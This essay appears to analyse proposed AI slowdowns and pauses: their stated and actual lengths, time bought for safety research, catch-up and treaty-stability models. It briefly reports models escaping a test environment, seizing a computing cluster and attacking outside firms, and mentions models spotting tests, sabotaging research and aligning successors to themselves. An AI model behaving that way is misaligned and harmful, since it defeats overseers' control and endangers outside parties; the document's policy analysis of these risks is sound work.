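# How long AI slowdowns might last, and what each extra year is worth to safety research

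## What does it mean to buy time for AI safety research?

Buying time for AI safety research means deliberately delaying more capable AI so that safety researchers can make more progress before it arrives. A government could impose a delay by law, several governments could agree to one by treaty, or a company could hold back its own work. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", in a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The value of such a delay depends on how long it lasts and what researchers could do with it.

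### Frontier models and safety research

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these models are computer programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers first train them on very large amounts of data, then refine them with further training. Both stages use compute (short for "computational resources"), which means the chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. Large training runs need so many specialised chips that governments could plausibly track them, which is why many proposals for slowing AI rely on limiting or redirecting compute.

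Alignment is a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment researchers study how to train that propensity into a model and how to check whether the model has it. Checking has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Safety research is broader than alignment and also includes interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a model, and the monitoring and containment of models that nobody yet trusts.

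Many people who want more time want it before companies automate AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, and the evaluation group METR estimates from current trends that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Models could then improve faster than companies' methods for monitoring and controlling them. OpenAI faced a form of this problem in July 2026, when several of its unreleased models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside firms. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, includes among its list of dangers that capable models could sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves.

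How urgent it is to buy time depends on how much automation speeds up AI progress, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while the research group Epoch AI had found no acceleration in its own measurements as of August 2026. The Institute for Progress says full automation might only keep progress at its current rate.

Delay also has uses outside research. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cited both time to solve the problems themselves and time for society to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also spoken of pacing development so that society can "harden" around new capabilities. But people forgo other benefits while they wait, such as faster economic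 growth and new cures for diseases.

### Pauses, slowdowns and what ends them

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI progress. A pause is the extreme case, in which improvement of the most capable AI models stops for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. The AI Futures Project offers American lawmakers a version of each. Under its pause, companies could have to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. A milder rule would let progress continue more slowly by requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on running models for those customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

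A pause's exit condition is the event, date or finding that ends it. Often this is a date, but a conditional halt has no end date and ends only when a stated condition is met. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, have drafted a conditional halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would have states halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. People could keep using current, safe applications in the meantime.

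A developer's or country's lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, limits how long it can pause alone without losing first place. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized a debate among people worried about AI in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He wrote that if the West is on the verge of creating dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the right length for a pause looks like 1.9999 years. He added that nobody may know how large the lead is or when dangerous AI is close.

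Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Nobody knows how long it would last, but the AI Futures Project assumes, for illustration, that at full speed 1.5 years would pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that assumption, an extra six months within takeoff would give researchers a third more time to study the systems of that period.

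### Announced length, actual length and years bought

A "one-year pause" may mean three different lengths of time. The announced length is the time written into the law, treaty or pledge. The actual length is the time between work stopping and resuming. The years bought are how much later a given AI capability arrives than it would have without the slowdown.

Suppose governments announce a 24-month pause in AI development but lift it after 12 months because voters have tired of it. Chip factories keep running during the pause, and AI companies stockpile the chips. After the restart, the companies use the stockpile to progress at twice the usual speed for six months, then return to the usual speed. They make a year's progress in those six months, so they recover six of the 12 months they lost. The pause therefore buys six months for safety research, even though it was announced as 24 months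 and lasts 12.

Strictly, six months is the answer only for capabilities that lay a year or more ahead when the pause began. Nearer ones arrive before the companies have finished catching up, and for those the delay is longer. Counting from the first day of the pause:

| Arrival without the pause | Arrival with the pause | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 6 months | 15 months | 9 months |
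| 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |

A claim about years bought is hard to interpret unless it specifies which capability is delayed. The same pause could delay the next model by one amount and takeoff by another, so people concerned about each could correctly give different figures.

Researchers disagree about how much AI capabilities would catch up after a pause. *Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts analysis of limits on training compute, describes two simplified models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length *t* delays capabilities by *t*. In the other, companies return to an underlying curve of progress once they are free to, and the delay eventually disappears. The analysis places the truth somewhere between the two but does not estimate where. Part of the disagreement is about how large an effect would come from compute overhang,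 which is computing power that builds up unused during a pause and allows a fast catch-up afterwards.

A pause can also delay AI progress by less than its full length. Alexander reports an objection to the 2023 letter that companies may need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, a six-month ban on training would not delay them. The AI Futures Project concedes that under its own proposed pause, companies might generate training data for later use, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

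The time a slowdown buys also depends on rivals. If the leading company stops alone for a year and its nearest rival is three months behind, the rival reaches the next capability three months after the leader would have, so the world gains three months and the leader loses its whole lead. This assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's, which may be wrong. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal.

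A pause can end earlier or later than announced. A legislature can repeal it, or a court can find it illegal. As an example of how a pause could last longer, Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), points to the moratoria on human cloning, which governments may never lift.

Slowing AI progress without pausing it can also buy years. Halving the speed of progress for two years delays later capabilities by one year, provided companies don't make up any of the lost progress afterwards. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario written as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, from 2030 to 2040. This buys ten years, but that figure doesn't show how long any single measure in the plan remains in force.

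### Why length and value need a joint answer

An extra year is worth little to researchers who cannot finish anything in it. Serial time is the calendar time that research needs, however many people work on it, because each step depends on the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) illustrates this with engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to identify, build and test an improvement, probably over several rounds, and without better tools, extra staff cannot remove the wait between rounds.

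Nate Soares of MIRI gave a numerical example of serial time in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at nearly all cognitive tasks) takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces of five years. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each, and hiring more researchers does not shorten a strand. If such an AI is 26 years away, researchers have time to finish. If someone brings it forward by two years, researchers run out of time, even if they gain all 900 person-years of parallel work in return. By the same arithmetic, if the AI is 24 years away, a slowdown that delays it by six months would leave all four strands unfinished, while a delay of one year would give researchers time to complete them.

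The figures are made up, and Soares's real picture of the field is more complicated. It is also debatable how much of alignment research is serial. Soares considers observing existing models mostly parallel, because many people can do it at once, and developing theories of how minds work mostly serial. In the worst case, Soares thinks, such a theory has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of it. That would make it a long-horizon agenda, meaning safety research that takes many years to yield anything usable. Epoch AI gives a reason to think this balance can shift. Teams of coordinated AI agents let a project use more compute productively at once, so work that needs a long series of steps today may need a shorter one later.

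The value of a slowdown to safety research depends on how long it lasts and how the value of the research grows with the time gained. Suppose a project needs ten years, but AI will automate AI research in three. A six-month pause would still leave the project six and a half years short. The project would gain nothing directly, although others may find a use for its early results. If its researchers had known they would get only six extra months, they might have chosen a different project.

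Two slowdowns can also have the same expected duration, meaning the average of their possible lengths weighted by probability, but differ in which research projects they give time to finish. Suppose there is no catch-up, so a slowdown's length equals the years it buys. One slowdown is certain to last three years. Another has a three-in-four chance of collapsing after six months and a one-in-four chance of lasting ten and a half years, so its expected duration is also three years. If automation is otherwise three years away, the risky slowdown gives both a five-year project and the ten-year project a one-in-four chance of finishing, whereas under the steady slowdown the five-year project always finishes and the ten-year project never does.

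Let *p(t)* be the probability that a slowdown buys *t* years and *V(t)* the value of the research that those years make possible. The expected value of the slowdown to research is the sum of *p(t)* × *V(t)* over every possible *t*. Calculating *V* at the average length is guaranteed to give the same result only if *V* is a straight line, meaning that each extra year is worth as much as the one before.

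## How long would the proposed slowdowns last, and what would end each one?

People have proposed slowing AI by anything from a few weeks to several decades. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for gaining "an extra year or two". On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. The longest proposals are halts that would end only when certain conditions are met, which could take decades. The table lists the proposals from shortest to longest, with the halts that have no end date last.

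| Proposal | What would stop or slow | Stated length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period (November 2026) | Use of a new frontier model to improve later models | 14 days per model | The date |
| Waiting period that Amodei wants in law (November 2026) | The same, at every frontier company | 60–90 days per model at first | The date, which a government agency could move back |
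| Future of Life Institute letter (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The date, or possibly confidence in safety |
| Amodei's first essay on pacing (September 2026) | Nothing stops, but capabilities improve more slowly | One or two extra years | No single event |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A (July 2026) | Nothing stops, but companies approach superintelligence slowly | Ten years' delay | The arrival of superintelligence in 2040 |
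| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | None | Scientific consensus on safety, plus strong public support |
| MIRI's draft agreement (November 2025) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | "Potentially decades" | The ability to develop superintelligence safely |
| *AI 2040*, Plan S (July 2026) | AI development, indefinitely | More than 25 years, in one reading | Open |
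| Yudkowsky's moratorium (March 2023) | Large training runs worldwide | Indefinite, perhaps 30 years or more | Open, but tied to making superhuman AI safe |

### The six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

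The letter calls for a pause of at least six months but gives no reason for choosing that length, and its exit condition is unclear. The signatories also wrote that labs should develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. If that was the exit condition, the pause had no fixed end date and would probably have lasted longer than six months, since it is hard to see how researchers could have become that confident by September 2023.

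No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month ban might have barely changed the company's plans. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July and released its first model in November.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense". The models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about aligning more dangerous ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He objects to the timing of the pause more than to its length, so if he is right, two years would not have helped much either.

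### A delay of ten years

Under Plan A, the main scenario in *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree on a slowdown that each can verify. Companies in several countries then approach superintelligence slowly, sharing everything about their work except model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

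Readers discussed why the slowdown would last ten years, rather than three or thirty, under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario. One reader's explanation was that treaties are fragile. In this reader's view, the authors expect the agreement to collapse eventually and the race to resume, so they want to slow AI only as far as this lets alignment research outpace the rest of the field. Another reader understood that the authors preferred Plan A to a longer halt partly because they did not see what people would do differently with the extra time. This reader suggested raising human intelligence first. One of the authors replied that doing so across the whole population would probably take more than 60 years.

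Even people who worked on the scenario disagree about its length. A staff member at Lightcone, which spent months on the project, would rather aim for a halt of more than 25 years or a variant of Plan A with much tighter limits on chips. In Plan A as published, computing power keeps growing while governments hold back improvements in algorithms. The variant would hold back computing power and let algorithms improve, and its proposer thinks that in many circumstances this would gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

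The halt of more than 25 years is a version of Plan S, an alternative to Plan A that the authors sketched in less detail. They left its outcome ambiguous, so it has no clear exit condition. One of them still called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

### Halts with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign the six-month letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week after its publication, he wrote in *Time* magazine that the world needed an indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would cap the compute anyone could use to train a model and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

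Yudkowsky did not say how anyone would decide to end the moratorium, but he roughly estimated how long the safety work might take. Researchers took more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the capabilities of 2023. He thought making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long, which suggests 30 years or more. The comparison is weak evidence for that number, because how long one research problem took is a poor guide to how long a different one will take.

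In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it. As Scher and colleagues report, the signatories set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: scientists must broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and under control, and the public must strongly support developing it. Safety researchers could at most bring about the scientific consensus, and the prohibition would continue if voters still did not want superintelligence. The statement also names no body to judge whether the consensus is broad enough, so a government that wanted to resume development could argue that it already was.

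MIRI's draft agreement, from the following month, shows how such a prohibition might work. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies could not legally repeat even that run. Because better algorithms could make models under the limit more capable, the agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and let the parties change the limits later. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

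The halt in the draft agreement would end only when people can develop superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades because alignment research is at such an early stage. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

In November 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. His pause could end sooner than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because a "much better place" is a lower bar than a scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe. The bar is also vaguer, so companies could easily disagree about whether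 they had reached it.

### What AI companies and their staff have asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down yet, and it specifies neither how long a slowdown should last nor what should end it. More than 1,200 people signed it. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, and did not want a pause.

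Because the letter doesn't say how long a slowdown should last, people who disagree about the length could all sign it. Mowshowitz collected some of their comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, promised to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever". An employee of Google DeepMind came close to stating an exit condition, writing that the world needs the option of a slowdown until researchers can test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters, and not just whether it behaves well now. The signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of those companies' combined staff, so the letter is not good evidence of what most employees want. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed it, however.

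Amodei's September essay went further and asked for an immediate slowdown. Two developments had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and in July OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

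Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training. He believes researchers can learn so much from today's models that even one or two extra years of alignment work, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His essay proposes a three-step plan: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

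In the sequel, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against MIRI's draft, under which China would also stop, provided each country could detect cheating by the other. The loss of benefits counts against every proposal in the table, and more heavily against the longer ones. The main dispute is whether companies can build powerful AI safely at roughly the present pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic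 and social effects. He objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful operation will also be enough for the systems that come next.

### The dispute over the 14-day wait

Anthropic's waiting period lasts for 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction in check. Each model helps to build the next, so a wait between them slows the whole sequence.

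Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait than Anthropic's own. He suggests an initial 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's own wait to pressure from competition and investors. Amodei has said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

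Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. According to The Straits Times, staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost speechless at how inadequate the 14 days are. He supposes that Anthropic goes through six more generations of models between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point when it can no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress stopped during the waits, the world would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay that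 outcome whatever its competitors do, so he does not accept their behaviour as a reason to keep the wait short.

His arithmetic overstates the delay from each waiting period, because research would continue with the best model already in use. Suppose the old model lets researchers work three times as fast as they could unaided, and the new one four times as fast. During a 14-day wait, they do 42 days' worth of unaided work instead of 56. Once they can use the new model, they need 3.5 days to make up the difference. With these invented numbers, each wait delays research by 3.5 days, and six waits delay it by 21 days.

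Two published estimates account for this effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates how much the waits would delay two stages in the automation of work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence.

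| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delay grows with each milestone because the waits add up from one model to the next. The figures all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland describes his figures as medians of wide distributions. He also assumes, generously, that the 60–90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that could exempt small improvements would lose less time.

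Gould and Bostock conclude that the waits would not provide the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In their estimates, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days under the 14-day wait and 2.1 days under the 60-day wait. If the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days per model, or longer if the ratio kept falling. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule on that scale, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it was trained at least nine months earlier.

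Besides the waiting period, Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland estimates that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Lifland welcomes the waits as practice, but he disagrees with Amodei about how much time researchers need. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and he doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then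 try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

A short wait looks more useful if its purpose is testing. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that companies test each new model for at least 10 days before using it internally for anything else. The minimum might rise to 90 days for more capable models, because their problems, such as those that appear only in swarms or over long tasks, are harder to find quickly. This reason for choosing a particular number of days does not depend on how much the wait delays superintelligence.

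### Where the lengths come from

Yudkowsky's 30 years or more, Lifland's many years and Amodei's one or two are judgments of how much time safety research needs. They differ widely, partly because the three disagree about how hard alignment is and partly because they want different results. Amodei wants to reduce the risk greatly, whereas Lifland wants high confidence that superintelligence will be aligned. Someone could consistently believe that the first would take two years and the second twenty.

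Other proposed lengths depend on what rivals or politics will allow. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This compares six weeks with competitors' progress and doesn't show how long it takes to secure and align a model. If Plan A lasts ten years because treaties eventually collapse, its length also depends on politics.

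A proposal for a short slowdown is poor evidence that its author thinks researchers need little time. Amodei, for example, adopted 14 days, recommended 60 to 90 days, and hopes for a year or two. Axios reports that AI developers increasingly agree that they may soon need to slow down, but that no lab can realistically do so alone.

How long a pause could last before rivals catch up depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Only a halt that covers every country could last as long as safety research requires, which is why so much of their draft concerns tracking chips and inspecting data centres.

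## How long would a slowdown really last once it began?

A law or treaty can state how long a slowdown should last, but politics and rivals will help determine how long it actually lasts. People can at best assign a probability to each possible length in advance. The expected duration can then depend mostly on a very long slowdown that is unlikely to happen.

### How a rare long pause dominates the average

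Suppose that a pause, once begun, has a 60% chance of lasting six months, a 30% chance of lasting two years and a 10% chance of lasting twenty years. On these invented numbers, the expected duration is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 years.

The median length of the pause is six months, and nine times out of ten it would end well before the mean of 2.9 years. Most of that mean comes from the twenty-year case, which has a one-in-ten chance but contributes 2.0 years, or about 69%.

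The expected duration of a pause therefore depends largely on the chance of a very long one. If *p* is the chance of the twenty-year case and the other two keep their relative odds, the expected duration is 1 + 19*p* years. That is just under two years if *p* is 5%, and ten and a half years if *p* is 50%.

The estimate should also change as the pause goes on. If this pause is still running after seven months, it cannot be the six-month case. The odds are then three to one that it will last two years rather than twenty, and the expected total length rises from 2.9 years to 6.5.

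A pause can also be described by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it ends, given that it has not ended yet. With a constant, continuous hazard of 20% a year, the expected duration is 1 / 0.2 = 5 years, and the median is about three and a half years. The chance of lasting at least *t* years is e^(−0.2*t*), so the chance of reaching ten years is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. If the pause instead faced one vote a year, with a 20% chance of ending at each, it would survive ten votes about 10.7% of the time.

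Each independent cause adds to the yearly chance that a slowdown ends. If that chance were 20%, and half of it came from the danger that a rival would catch up, a treaty that removed only that danger would double the expected duration from five years to ten.

The chance that a real pause ends in a given year, if it has lasted that long, is unlikely to stay constant. It would rise if cheating became more tempting or the burdens grew, and fall if people got used to the restrictions.

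### How long one country can stop alone

A country that pauses alone is unlikely to be overtaken at first, but the risk becomes high as its rival catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This is because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

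Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for how a six-month lead could last a year. The follower makes progress partly through its own research, at a steady speed, and partly by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it approaches. If *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops, then

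catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress at first, *u* is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the lead, so a six-month lead lasts about twelve months. If the follower copied nothing, it would last six. Catching up would take a year if copying at first supplied 94% of the follower's progress and the lead were four months, or if it supplied 58% and the lead were eight months.

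Nobody has measured these shares. Gan infers them from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the formula shows how the one-year estimate could be right but is not independent evidence for it. Scher and colleagues put the catch-up time at only around six months.

A leader that slows down could stay ahead for longer than one that stops. In Gan's full model, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, with half of the leader's compute going to capabilities research. If the leader cut that share to 0.85%, takeoff would last about 47 months, and the follower would catch up only at the end of it. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up after 12 months.

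The slower path is not clearly safer, because the follower keeps developing dangerous AI with less safety research. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 67% on the slow path, even with a quarter of the leader's compute spent on safety, and 29% with a twelve-month pause devoted to safety research. Those figures assume that all danger ends when the first country completes takeoff. If the danger lasts until the follower also completes takeoff, the chance stays at 67% on the slow path but rises to 94% with the pause.

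The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it too wants AI development to be safe. Slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security might even lengthen the American lead that remains once AI reaches superhuman levels, since American companies cannot yet keep their models safe from foreign governments. If neither happens, the project expects domestic measures to gain at most a year or so.

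A single company has even less time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that competitors would overtake a leading company within one to twelve months. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety plans by how much political will they need and assigns each an amount of time. The table collects these figures, most of which are rough judgments or planning assumptions.

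| Who slows down | Time available | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | 2–9 months | Greenblatt |
| The leading company | 1–12 months | *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* |
| The United States | About 6 months | Scher and colleagues |
| The United States | About a year | AI Futures Project |
| American companies, with strong government backing | 1–3 years | Greenblatt |
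| The United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere | A couple of years | Scher and colleagues |
| Many countries, with strong cooperation | 10 years | Greenblatt |
| Countries in an international agreement | Years, potentially decades | AI Futures Project |

The expected duration therefore depends heavily on which kind of slowdown begins. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* summarises and disputes the argument of the writer Leicht, who thinks a pause by one country is more likely than a well-designed one. If Leicht is right, the outcome will probably be one of those near the top of the table.

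### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

An agreement between the leading countries removes the pressure from the nearest outside rival, but its members could cheat. Gan models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower six months behind and finds that cheating becomes harder to deter as the pause goes on.

Both countries stop improving their models, so the gap between them stays the same, but their stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that starts late in the pause therefore runs faster than one that starts early. The follower would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused if it started at the beginning, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader would have to notice and restart its own research within that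 time to avoid falling behind.

Gan describes the temptation to cheat with four payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival never responds, and the rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, advancing is better whatever the other country does, because 3.2 is more than 2.5 and 1.0 is more than 0.6. Both countries therefore race, although both would do better if both paused.

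Monitoring gives a country the chance to catch a cheating rival in time and restart its own development, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If the chance of timely detection is about 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would probably miss it. But if they have half as much time to detect it, they need twice as much monitoring for the same 32% chance.

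Each country pays for this monitoring, and neither will pay more than 1.5, which is how much more a mutual pause is worth to it than a race. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys enough monitoring only while a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pause, so they would no longer agree to continue.

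The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as some of Gan's other scenarios show.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would agree to continue |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would never agree |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months instead of being immediate | 10.9 |
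| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equals, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | They would never agree |

The example stops applying at month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheating follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. Equal safety research makes the pause safer, so both countries gain more from keeping it.

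The months are less precise than they look, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan also assumes less danger than the AI Futures Project, whose figures imply an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its rival would not believe its threat to restart. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, so the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, the countries have less to gain from pausing, and the agreement lasts about three days.

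The argument also holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In this model, the leader would still complete takeoff first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months. Cheating therefore gains the follower nothing decisive if only finishing first matters.

The mechanism is more robust. Growing compute makes late cheating faster, so if the stock of chips stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink as the pause went on. This supports the Lightcone staff member's variant of Plan A, which would restrict chips more tightly, although it allows better algorithms, which could also speed up a secret programme. Gan reads Plan A itself as including a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any pause in the table.

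### Other ways an agreement could break down

Software techniques can accumulate during a slowdown, as chips can. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that a country that broke the agreement could immediately use all the software techniques the agreement had banned. Forethought thinks a single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week. More companies and countries would acquire the means to do this during the 2030s, and each might move first out of fear that another would. Inspections that take months would be too slow, and a week is far less time than anyone has in Gan's example.

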